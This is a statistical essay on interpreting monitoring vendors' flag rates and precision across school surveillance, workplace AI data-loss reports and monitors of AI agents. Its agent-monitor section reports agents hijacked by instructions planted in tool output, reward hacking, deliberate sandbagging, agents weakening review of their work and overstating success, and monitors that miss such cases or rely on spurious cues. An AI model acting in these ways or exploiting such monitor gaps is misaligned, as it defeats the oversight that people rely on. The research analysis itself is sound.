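| Detector | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, single detector | 93% | 57% | 11% |
| Synthetic images, ensemble | 62% | 13% | 1.4% |
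| Prompt injection, DeBERTa-v3 | 89% | 43% | 7% |
| Prompt injection, DistilBERT | 81% | 28% | 4% |

Stefan Axelsson had worked out the same effect for network intrusion detectors around 2000. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) want evaluations of deepfake defences to state the base rate they assume whenever they report precision.

The figures in the table are calculations, but Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to measure the drop. Their detector looks for sudden moves in the price of S&P 500 futures, as a way of finding economic announcements, and official records show which detections were real. The precision depended heavily on the dates they searched:

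- On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, every candidate was a real announcement, so no detection could be false.
- On the first Friday of each month, when US employment figures usually come out, 82% of candidates were real and 9% of detections were false.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, when inflation figures come out, about 10% of candidates were real and 82% of detections were false.

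Tests on the Federal Reserve dates and first Fridays would have led people to expect an average precision of 95.5% for the inflation dates, but the measured value was 18.3%. The Federal Reserve dates couldn't be used to measure false positives because they included no days without an announcement. A vendor that tests its software mainly on confirmed cases of self-harm would have the same problem. Combining all the dates gives a false share of 59%, which isn't close to the result for any of the three groups. A single precision figure for all of a vendor's customers could mislead in the same way.

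Huang and colleagues assume that sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over from one setting to another. In their data, the equation predicted the precision on the inflation dates almost exactly. The assumption does not always hold, because some harmless material is harder to tell from an incident. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied software that looks for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then tested several detectors. One had an 88% chance of scoring a random attacked session above a random harmless one, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would flag about 20% of all sessions and raise 12 false alerts for every true one. A vendor could then announce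 in a press release that "1 in 5 agent sessions" showed signs of an attack, ten times the true rate.

That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions in the rest and 3.9% with only hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues also tried AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 31% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 4% in another. So even a vendor's carefully measured false-positive rate may not hold for a particular customer. For example, a school whose pupils are writing about war poetry or *Romeo and Juliet* produces many hard negatives.

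Precision can be low even when an algorithm wrongly flags few people. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, found that algorithms wrongly flagged only 5% to 9% of the people who did not harm themselves and caught 45% to 82% of those who did. Yet only 6% to 17% of flags were correct at the studies' own base rates, and the review puts the figure at 0.1% for low-prevalence populations. These algorithms predict suicide or self-harm that leads to hospital treatment. A school monitor could well have much higher precision, because recognising a message about suicidal thoughts is easier than predicting self-harm and such messages are more common than hospital admissions, but its vendor would still have to measure it.

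### What confirmed flags add

Suppose the vendor does have reviewers check a random sample of its flags, and publishes the precision, *p*. There is then another way to write the base rate. Flagged units are a share *f* of the total, and a share *p* of them are incidents. Let *m* be the share of incidents among the remaining, unflagged units. Then:

π = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

A reader who knows only the flag rate *f* cannot narrow down the base rate π at all. It could be anywhere from 0%, if the precision *p* and the incident rate among unflagged units *m* are both zero, to 100%, if both are 100%. Knowing *p* gives a lower bound. With a flag rate of 2% and a precision of one-third, the flagged incidents make up about 0.67% of all units, so the base rate must be at least that high. It could still be nearly 99%, because nobody has checked the 98% of units without a flag.

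An upper bound on the base rate requires a limit on *m*, the share of unflagged units that are incidents. If *m* is at most 0.1%, unflagged incidents add no more than about 0.1 percentage points, and the base rate lies between 0.67% and 0.77%. The limit has to be tight to be useful. If *m* could be as high as 1%, the upper bound would rise to 1.65%, and the unflagged text could contain more incidents than the flagged text. People have to read a random sample of the unflagged text to establish a limit on *m*.

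Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used the same reasoning early in the pandemic. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, so an upper bound based on test results alone would have been close to 100%. They therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was plausible because most people needed symptoms or contact with a case to get a test. Together with a rough range for the tests' false negatives, this assumption put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%.

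The matching assumption for monitoring is that unflagged text is no more likely to be an incident than flagged text. This is true of any detector that does better than chance, and it means the base rate cannot be higher than the precision. With a precision of one-third, the base rate would lie between 0.67% and 33%. That range is safe to conclude, but too wide to help a school decide how many counsellors it needs.

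Manski and Molinari could assume that every positive infection test was correct because false positives were very rare, and *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) could do the same. That assumption isn't safe for flags on AI use, and precision can vary widely even within one system. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a ranking of security risks in AI applications with a large collection of incidents that a classifier had sorted by type. The classifier's precision ranged from 13% to 93% across risk types. At a flag rate of 2%, the lower bound on the base rate would be 0.26% with the lowest precision and 1.86% with the highest. Securly's 2% combines self-harm, violence and bullying, so a single precision for the total could hide a similar spread.

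### Is a flag rate at least an upper limit on harm?

A 2% flag rate shows that the detector correctly identified incidents in at most 2% of prompts. If the detector caught every incident, the true incident rate could not be above 2% either, but detectors miss some. The flag rate exceeds the true rate only when false flags outnumber missed incidents. With a flag rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, that requires a false-positive rate above about 0.4%. If the sensitivity were 20% and there were no false positives, a 2% flag rate would mean that 10% of prompts were incidents.

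For rare incidents, the worst-case reading will often be correct. Dobi and colleagues note that when violations are rare, false positives raise the measured rate more than missed violations lower it. But a vendor that sets a high threshold to spare its customers false alarms may miss more violations than it falsely flags, which would make the measured rate too low. An outsider cannot tell from the flag rate which error is larger.

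Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case from their own company, Lumivate, which makes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects from the transcripts. Common problems included items appearing in the cart that customers had not ordered, and orders failing to go through after customers had confirmed them. The check responded only to crashes and to failures of a few fixed rules. A language model that graded the conversations often detected problems, but its notes had no effect on the check. In a set of 220 conversations, the model recorded a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed all 220.

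When the flag rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives a base rate of zero or less for any detector that does better than chance, whatever error rates one assumes, so it cannot correct for missed incidents. Zhang and colleagues studied a single product and deliberately tested it with difficult orders, and their count of 23 defects rests on one analyst's review, so their figures are weak evidence of how often other monitors miss problems. But their case does show that a monitor can report a rate of zero while its customers are having problems it was never set up to flag.

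## What share of flags turn out to be real when outsiders check?

Companies that monitor students rarely publish how many of their alerts are false, but public school districts in the United States often have to release records on request. Through a public records request, the Associated Press obtained data on more than 1,200 alerts that Gaggle, a school monitoring firm, sent the district of Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. Lurye reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025) that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework.

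Officials therefore considered a little over one-third of the alerts, or roughly 400, to be about real issues. In one false alarm, the principal's office called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity, and students who had kept copies showed that the alert was wrong. With 1,200 alerts, random variation would shift the one-third share by less than three percentage points either way, but it could also change for other reasons, such as the software's settings. The district later adjusted these to reduce false alerts, so the software's precision may since have improved.

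The one-third figure is also the precision after a first human check. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* that Gaggle's algorithm sends a screenshot of each suspicious item to the company's reviewers, who alert the school only if they think the issue might be serious. If these reviewers discard mostly harmless items, the algorithm's own precision must be lower than one-third. Suppose it had flagged 6,000 items in Lawrence and the reviewers had dropped 4,800 of them without losing a single real issue. The algorithm's precision would then have been 400 out of 6,000, or about 7%. A vendor that publishes unreviewed flags could therefore have a precision well below the Lawrence figure even if its detector is as good as Gaggle's.

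### False alarms and non-issues

A detector makes an error when it flags something that isn't there, such as nudity in an ordinary photograph. Officials can also call an alert a non-issue when the detector was right, for example if a student wrote about real distress that a counsellor already knew about. Some alerts fall in between. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in Lawrence in 2024, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The words were there, but mentioning mental health in an essay is weak evidence that anyone needs help.

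The published Lawrence figures don't separate these cases, so the precision depends on what counts as a correct alert.

| What counts as a correct alert | Alerts that qualify, out of about 1,200 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| An imminent threat of suicide or violence | "Dozens", so perhaps 24 to 99 | 2% to 8% |
| Anything that officials considered an issue | About 400 | About 33% |
| Anything except the false alarms from homework | Up to about 1,000 | Up to 83% |

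The first row uses the schools' claim, made in defence of the software, that it has detected dozens of imminent threats. Officials did not say whether those detections all fell within the ten months of data, so the share may be lower than 2%. The last row assumes that homework caused all of the detector's errors. The photography class shows that this assumption is too generous.

People can also disagree about whether a single alert was correct. In 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said the context showed it was no threat. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, but Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the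 school had treated the message as a "teachable moment". Whether the alert counts as a false alarm depends on whether the software is meant to find violent language or students who are planning violence.

Some school staff use an even broader standard. In Vancouver, Washington, another district that uses Gaggle, officials say alerts are warranted even when they turn out to be false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor there, said the alerts gave her a chance to meet students she might not have met before. By that standard almost every alert is a success, so the resulting precision would not show how many students were in danger.

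In Lawrence, school board member Anne Costello defended the software by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." Low precision alone doesn't show that she is wrong. A district could reasonably accept 20 or even 50 unnecessary alerts to reach one student who was about to attempt suicide. Whether the trade is good depends on how much a false alert harms the student, and on whether the real alerts led to help that the student would not otherwise have received.

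### Why Vancouver and Polk County do not give a precision

The Vancouver records are more detailed than those from Lawrence, but nobody has published a count of the false alarms in them. Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the district what kind of content Gaggle flagged, and the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. More than 1,000 of the software's flags were for suicide, and nearly 800 were for possible violent threats. Bryan and Lurye write that many alerts were serious and many others were false alarms, including an essay about the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends. That description is compatible with a precision of 20% or 80%.

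One Vancouver counsellor, who receives three or four alerts a month, estimated that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of them. This is one person's impression of a few dozen alerts a year. A call to parents also doesn't confirm an incident, since a school may call to find out whether there is one.

The district's figures show that nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about 1 in 4. One student there had to explain herself to the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. More creative writing could explain part of the school's higher rate, but so could more distress among its students. Comparing the precision of alerts at the school with that in the rest of the district would help distinguish between these explanations.

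In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that the district's school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Dividing 72 by 500 gives about 14%, which looks like a precision but isn't one, for several reasons:

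- A student can be in real distress without meeting the legal test for hospitalisation, so some of the other 428 alerts were probably correct.
- A hospitalisation records what the authorities decided at the time. Some of the 72 students may not have been in danger, just as the girl in Tennessee may not have been.
- Many of Gaggle's alerts concern bullying or threats of violence, and the right response to those is rarely a hospital.
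- The 500 alerts may be only those that reached the safety programme.

The last of these could matter a lot. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so 500 alerts in four years is about 1.25 a year per 1,000 students. In Vancouver, about 100 of every 1,000 students were the subject of an alert in one year, some 80 times as many. Student behaviour is unlikely to differ that much between two districts using the same company's software. More likely, Polk County's other alerts went to principals or counsellors, or the district had chosen narrower settings. If the safety programme saw only the most serious alerts, the share of all alerts that led to hospitalisation was far below 14%.

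### How common is human review?

In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) used a database of government purchases and an index of education products to identify 14 companies that sell this kind of monitoring to American schools. Two people coded what each company's website said about its service in the first half of 2024. Ten companies reported using AI to flag students' activity, and the other four did not explain how their automated alerts work. Only six of the 14 reported having staff who review the alerts.

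These counts describe what companies advertise, which may differ from what they do. The study lists Gaggle as having no human reviewers, although Bryan and Lurye describe the work of Gaggle's reviewers in detail. It lists Securly the same way, although analysts at Securly's On-Call service check alerts for schools. The study may have counted On-Call as after-hours support, which it recorded separately. If both companies are counted as having human review, the total is eight out of 14. Even so, a reader can't assume that a person has looked at a vendor's flags before the vendor counts them.

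There is even less evidence on whether the monitoring protects students. O'Daffer and colleagues found a "dearth of research" on whether these products improve outcomes or prevent harm. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND, which Bryan and Lurye cite, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 281 for suicide. Its officials believe the software has saved lives but don't measure how well it works.

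Precision alone can't show whether a vendor's product makes students safer. Every alert could be correct and still do no good if nobody had time to respond, a point that Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, made about districts with too few counsellors. A monitor with a precision of only 5% could save lives if the school handled the alerts well.

### Monitors of AI agents

Most available precision figures for AI agents come from benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with known correct labels. Researchers measure a monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate on these cases, then calculate what its precision would be at a realistic base rate.

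Abbasi and colleagues did this for the detectors of hijacked agents described earlier. Most of their tests used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. In the attacked sessions, instructions planted in a tool's output, such as an email, redirect the agent towards an attacker's goal. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then ran it on 831 new attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones.

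The detector that would raise 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contain attacks had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's precision was 7.6% in a test where 27% of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. A larger share of such sessions would lower it further.

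Another detector, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the harmless ones, for a measured precision of 100%. It succeeded because the benchmark's sessions were generated from templates, with a different one for each category. One of the detector's best clues was the token "2026", which appeared in most harmless sessions and hardly any attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark, which contains recorded runs by real AI models, the same detector flagged nothing. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 100% precision for a monitor that never raised an alert for its customers.

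A customer's own tools can cause the opposite failure, too many false alarms, if the detector never saw them in training. When Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding all tool names from the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, which is to predict whether a sequence of actions will lead to an unethical act, such as rigging university admissions. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The 1,000 sequences are artificial and come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical. The researchers calculated precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in real users' chatbot queries. They acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for how often AI models misbehave.

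| Monitor | Benchmark | Assumed base rate | Incidents missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with AUROC 0.879 | AgentDrift | 2% | 23% | 7.6% |
| Detector with AUROC 0.936 | AgentDrift | 2% | 32% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 2% | 13% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemma3-27B | PreAct-Bench | 8% | 14% | 35% |
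| gpt-oss-120B | PreAct-Bench | 8% | 62% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | PreAct-Bench | 8% | 31% | 100% |

The PreAct-Bench rows look better partly because of the higher base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the precision of Google's Gemma3-27B would fall from 35% to about 11%. GPT-5.4 made no false predictions, but if half of the 1,000 sequences were ethical, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Its precision at the same 2% base rate could then be as low as 70%.

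The table also shows how a vendor can raise precision by letting more incidents go unflagged. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B was correct in 90% of its flags but missed 62% of the unethical sequences, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14% but most of its flags were wrong. The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% and its precision was at least 70%. None of the seven models for which they reported both figures met this standard.

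### 3,000 false alarms for 2,000 real catches

OpenTools' November 2026 news article *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in agents' logs, a precision of 40%. The article appears to be based on a pilot that Hall and Thompson (2026) describe in an October blog post, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

Hall and Thompson reran a test by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. For the original test, people reviewed 2,690 records of agents working on software and research tasks. The reviewers confirmed 1,014 as harmless and found some notable behaviour in the other 1,676. The main kinds were reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring, and sandbagging, in which it performs badly on purpose. At a false-positive rate of 5%, METR's best monitors caught 80% to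 90% of the bad runs, while the strongest models in the rerun caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging came from a model that METR had told to sabotage its work, so real cases may be harder to spot.

In the reviewed records, bad runs outnumber harmless ones. If a monitor caught 85% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, about 97% of its flags would be real. If only 2% of runs were bad, 26% of the same monitor's flags would be real. METR warns against treating the frequency of bad runs in its collection as a base rate, because its staff searched for them and deliberately produced many of them.

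The 3,000 false alarms can't be a count from the same records, since 5% of 1,014 harmless runs is only about 51. The ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches presumably comes from applying the measured error rates to many more logs, which requires assuming what share of those logs contain misbehaviour. With a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the ratio would be right if that share were about 3.3%. If the share were 2%, there would be about 5,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches, and if it were 0.1%, there would be about 100,000.

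Real base rates may vary by that much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports results from using a language model to check 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, under rules that staff at the research organisation Transluce had refined by checking sessions by hand. In a public collection of sessions, the model flagged 1.9% for a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and 1.8% for a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, it flagged 0.0% and 0.1%. These are flag rates, so the true rates could differ. But if they are roughly right, two customers could buy the same monitor with the same error rates, and one would get two or three false alarms for each real case caught while the other got about 50.

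Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet good enough when catching nearly every case is vital, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate still requires the monitor's error rates, because the flag-rate equation can't be solved without them.

A monitor's performance also depends on the evidence it receives. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could identify reward hacking from the task description, the agent's actions and the final result, without the records that show how the agent had obtained its reward. The model missed 65% of the hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than chance. METR's monitors did far better from transcripts alone, perhaps because the cheating in METR's tasks was visible in the code the agents wrote. The Tennessee case suggests that school software has a similar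 problem when it scores a single message without the surrounding chat.

### Applying these results to other vendors

Readers can't use the Lawrence figure to correct Securly's 2% or Check Point's 1 in 35. It comes from one district using a different company's product, was measured after human screening, and covers many kinds of documents and messages, whereas Securly's 2% covers only AI chats. Lawrence may also be unusual. Its students had complained about the software and later sued the district, and journalists have more reason to request records where people are complaining. For the benchmark figures, researchers know exactly which cases are real, but only because they made or selected those cases themselves.

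The results do justify not assuming that most flags are real. In Lawrence, most alerts were non-issues even after the vendor's staff had screened them, and most of the monitors in the table would raise more false flags than real ones at the stated base rates. Securly's 24,174 flagged prompts would include about 1,200 real incidents at a precision of 5%, about 8,000 at one-third and about 21,800 at 90%. Outsiders have measured or calculated precisions close to each of these for some monitor, so a reader with only the flag count can't rule out any of the three totals.

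It would be just as wrong to assume that most of a vendor's flags are false. Some monitors had high precision, and a detector for explicit statements of suicidal intent has an easier task than one that predicts an agent's next move. Low precision doesn't mean that incidents are rare, because monitors can miss them. The Lawrence data cover only what Gaggle reported, and the Vancouver counsellor who described three or four alerts a month said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

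Vendors may already have much of the information needed to narrow the range. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 school monitoring companies offer a dashboard for viewing alerts and tracking responses. If schools record which alerts were non-issues, as officials in Lawrence did, a company could calculate their share across all its customers. Lurye reports that companies closely guard their false-alert rates, and that the public can learn them only where schools track the data themselves.

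## Whom do a monitoring firm's customers represent?

A vendor could check every flag and still know only about the text its software scanned. That text comes from organisations that bought the product and switched on the right feature, from devices and AI tools the software covers, and from people who may have known it was running. Each of these factors can make the flag rate higher or lower than it would be among workers or students in general, and an outsider often can't tell which.

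Several security companies publish reports on workplace monitoring. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads that employees sent to AI tools in 2025. The company's software detected 579,113 instances of sensitive data in them, or about 2.6 per 100 prompts and uploads.

### From all organisations to the monitored text

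Organisations that buy monitoring differ from those that don't. Harmonic Security describes its customers as security-conscious enterprises in the US and UK. Their staff may have had more training in handling confidential data, which would lower the incident rate. But a company may also have become security-conscious because it holds many secrets or has already leaked some, which would raise the rate. The mix of industries matters too. Zscaler filters corporate internet traffic, and its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) attributes 23% of AI traffic to finance and insurance and less than 2% to education.

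Some customers never switch on the feature that produces the flags. The cloud security company Netskope found that half of organisations lack enforceable data protection policies for AI apps, so their employees can send sensitive data without setting off an alert. If a vendor includes these employees' prompts in the denominator, the rate will be too low, as happens with Securly's flags from districts that have Aware. Netskope concludes that its count of violations probably understates the real exposure. This is reasonable for the count, but less certain for the share of prompts that violate a policy. Organisations may have written policies because their staff handle more sensitive data, in which case a rate calculated from them alone would be too high for other organisations.

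Customers also decide which AI tools their employees can reach. Zscaler's customers blocked 39.2% of AI transactions, and employees can't paste secrets into a chatbot they can't open. Finance and insurance firms must account for 39.1% of all blocked transactions, and schools and universities for less than 1%, although the same report presents these figures as the share of each industry's own transactions that were blocked. The industry figures add up to exactly 100%, and none of them reaches the overall 39.2%, as at least one would have to if they were blocking rates. Combined with each industry's share of traffic, they imply that finance blocked about 66% of its own transactions and education about 15%. A low violation count at a bank may therefore reflect strict blocking more than careful employees.

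Software on a work computer misses whatever the employee types into a phone. It may still monitor personal accounts that the employee opens in a work browser, and Harmonic Security traced 16.9% of its sensitive instances to free personal accounts. The company warns that employees turn to personal devices, home networks and mobile hotspots when these accounts are blocked. As an estimate for all of their AI use, the monitored rate is too low if they take their riskiest work there and too high if they use their phones mostly for recipes and holiday plans.

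How much employees rely on personal accounts also varies widely between vendors' customers. Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves within businesses, puts personal accounts at 32.3% of ChatGPT use in its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026). Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the browser security firm LayerX, puts them at more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations. The two companies may count use differently, but both figures describe employees at businesses that pay for monitoring. A reader who saw only one of the figures would draw the opposite conclusion about which kind of account is more common from a reader who saw only the other.

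The reported rate depends on which tools the software can read, even when employees behave identically. Harmonic Security found sensitive data in 0.06% of prompts to design tools, 0.3% of prompts to translation tools and 3.2% of prompts to writing assistants. Design and translation tools together received about 28% of all prompts. A product that couldn't read those two kinds of tool would have reported about 3.5 instances per 100 prompts from the same workforce, instead of 2.6.

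Coding tools are a larger gap. Harmonic Security's data cover use in web browsers, and only 0.4% of the prompts went to coding tools. Cyberhaven found that about half of developers were using coding assistants by December 2025, and many of these assistants run outside the browser, in a code editor or a terminal. The browser prompts to coding tools contained about 3 sensitive instances per 100, close to the overall rate. But the rate for agents that open files by themselves could be higher, because they may send passwords that a developer would never have pasted, or lower, because they may send thousands of routine snippets.

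Finally, people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Harmonic Security describes an organisation whose engineers used fifteen different coding tools. After the organisation gave them an approved assistant and set up alerts for passwords and access keys across all the tools, credential exposure fell to zero. The engineers may have learned to keep passwords out of their prompts, or some may have moved to a tool that the alerts didn't cover. Either change would lower the monitored rate, but only the first would reduce the danger. Monitoring can also raise the rate. An employee whose prompt is blocked may reword it and try again, producing several flags, and employees who feel watched may stop asking casual questions, so that confidential work makes up a larger share of their remaining prompts.

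The prompts that monitoring software does not read can change the overall rate considerably. Suppose the software reads 60% of employees' AI prompts and 2% of those are sensitive. The overall rate is 1.4% if 0.5% of the remaining prompts are sensitive, and 3.6% if 6% are. More monitoring of the same 60% would not show which rate is correct.

### Four ways to count sensitive data

The table compares what four vendors published about sensitive data in workplace AI use. The number of organisations for Zscaler comes from a press release, Zscaler (2026).

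| Vendor | Unit | What counts as sensitive | Period | Customers | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security | Instances of sensitive data, in prompts and file uploads | Categories such as source code, legal text and merger plans | January to December 2025 | "Multiple enterprises" in the US and UK | 579,113 instances, or 2.6 per 100 prompts and uploads |
| Cyberhaven | Interactions, including prompts and copy-paste actions | Whatever the customer's rules mark as sensitive | 2025 | 222 companies | 39.7% of interactions |
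| Netskope | Policy violations | Whatever the customer's policy forbids | October 2024 to October 2025 | Number not given | 223 violations a month at the average organisation |
| Zscaler | Policy violations | Data that a policy stopped, such as names, identity numbers and source code | June to December 2025 | About 9,000 organisations | 410 million violations tied to ChatGPT |

Cyberhaven's rate is 15 times Harmonic Security's, but its customers aren't necessarily 15 times as careless. If a customer marks everything in its sales system as sensitive, pasting one harmless sentence from that system might count toward the rate. Cyberhaven left out customers that classify all their data as sensitive, but a customer that classifies 90% of it that way would remain. The rates also use different units, since one counts copying and pasting and the other counts prompts. An employee who types a question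 from memory creates a prompt without pasting anything, while one who assembles a prompt from four documents may create several copy-and-paste interactions.

The other two vendors give no rate, and rates calculated from their numbers are weak substitutes. Netskope's average organisation sent 18,000 prompts a month, which suggests 1.2 violations per 100 prompts. However, the charts show medians, and the organisation with the median number of violations may not be the one with the median number of prompts. Zscaler counted 120 billion ChatGPT transactions over a full year but counted violations for only seven months of it. If the transactions were spread evenly over the year, about 0.6% of them led to a violation.

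A Zscaler transaction is almost certainly not a prompt. Grammarly, a writing assistant, had 327 billion transactions, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT, and may well exchange data with its servers many times while someone writes a single email. It isn't among the ten applications with the most violations, so it must have had fewer than Google Gemini, which ranked tenth with 841,374. That is fewer than five violations per million transactions. In Harmonic Security's data, writing assistants, including Grammarly, had 32,000 sensitive instances per million prompts, more than the average tool.

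Even two reports from one vendor can disagree. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) found sensitive content in 4.37% of a million prompts and nearly 22% of 20,000 uploaded files from the second quarter of 2025. Both figures are well above the later report's 2.6 per 100 for the whole year, which includes that quarter. The earlier analysis covered just over 300 tools and the later one 665, and the extra tools may have attracted less sensitive text. The customers or the detector may also have changed. Netskope's two reports on AI use are even harder to reconcile. The earlier one gives the share of users who interact with AI apps each month as 15%. The newer one, which Netskope says covers a subset of its customers, gives a weekly share of 34% for the median organisation in mid-2025. A weekly share can't exceed the monthly share for the same group of people, so the two reports must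 use different organisations, different users or a different definition of an AI app.

These rates therefore can't be ranked or averaged, and the true rate may lie outside their range. Comparisons within one report are safer because the same software produced both figures. Harmonic Security's finding that writing assistants receive far more sensitive text per prompt than design tools would probably hold if its definition of "sensitive" changed moderately.

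### Heavy users and large customers

A few people and organisations produce much of the AI use that vendors record. In Akamai's report, the average user had 36 conversations with AI, the bottom half had at most 12 each, and the top 5% had at least 144 each. The top 5% therefore account for at least 20% of all conversations and the bottom half for at most 17%, so a flag rate per conversation gives more weight to the top 5% of users than to the bottom half.

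The imbalance is larger between organisations. Netskope reports that the top 1% each send more than 1.4 million prompts a month. In a group of 100 typical customers, the largest would send more than the 50 smallest combined, since those 50 send at most 18,000 each, or 900,000 in total.

This matters whenever the largest customer has an unusual flag rate. The invented vendor below has five customers.

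| Customer | Prompts | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| B | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% |
| C | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| D | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| E | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,321 | 3.3% |

The pooled rate, which divides all flags by all prompts, is 3.3%, while the median customer's rate is 0.5%. Customer E supplies 96% of the flags, perhaps because one of its teams built a tool that pastes a client's record into every prompt. If E cancelled its contract, the vendor's rate would drop to 0.6% without any change in behaviour. The pooled rate can also be lower than the median. If E had only 80 flags, the pooled rate would be 0.2% and the median 0.4%.

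Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled rate is the chance that a prompt drawn at random from all the vendor's traffic was flagged, which is useful for estimating the total number of alerts. A company that wants to know what to expect from its own staff would do better to start with the median and the range.

Netskope's median organisation had 223 violations a month, involving 3% of its AI users, while the top quarter had about 2,100, involving 13%. Zscaler's total doesn't show how much its customers vary. Dividing its 410 million ChatGPT violations by 9,000 organisations and seven months gives a mean of about 6,500 per organisation per month, 29 times Netskope's figure for all AI apps. The companies count violations differently, but a few very large customers could also explain much of the gap, because they raise a mean far more than a median.

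### What cybercrime surveys got wrong

Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that estimates of the money lost to cybercrime had a similar problem. Most came from surveys that asked people how much they had lost, averaged the answers and multiplied by the population. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft had about 5,000 respondents, and its researchers discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and one because it contradicted the record. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total.

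Even honest answers from a representative sample of people can give a poor estimate if a few people bear most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with wealth. The richest 1% of Americans hold about a third of the country's wealth, so a random sample of 1,000 households would estimate that third from ten households. The US Survey of Consumer Finances deals with this by adding a separate sample of wealthy households. Vendors have the opposite problem, because their heaviest users are all in the data and the light users barely affect the pooled rate. Reporting the largest customers separately would also work here.

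Florêncio and Herley divide a survey's error into three parts, and they carry over to telemetry to different degrees:

- Sampling error arises when the people contacted differ from the population. It applies fully to telemetry, and more severely, since no vendor draws its customers at random.
- Non-response error arises when victims are more or less likely to answer than other people. Declining to buy monitoring, or leaving it switched off, has the same effect. Suppose 2% of companies have serious leaks and are five times as likely as the rest to buy monitoring. They would then make up about 9% of the vendor's customers.
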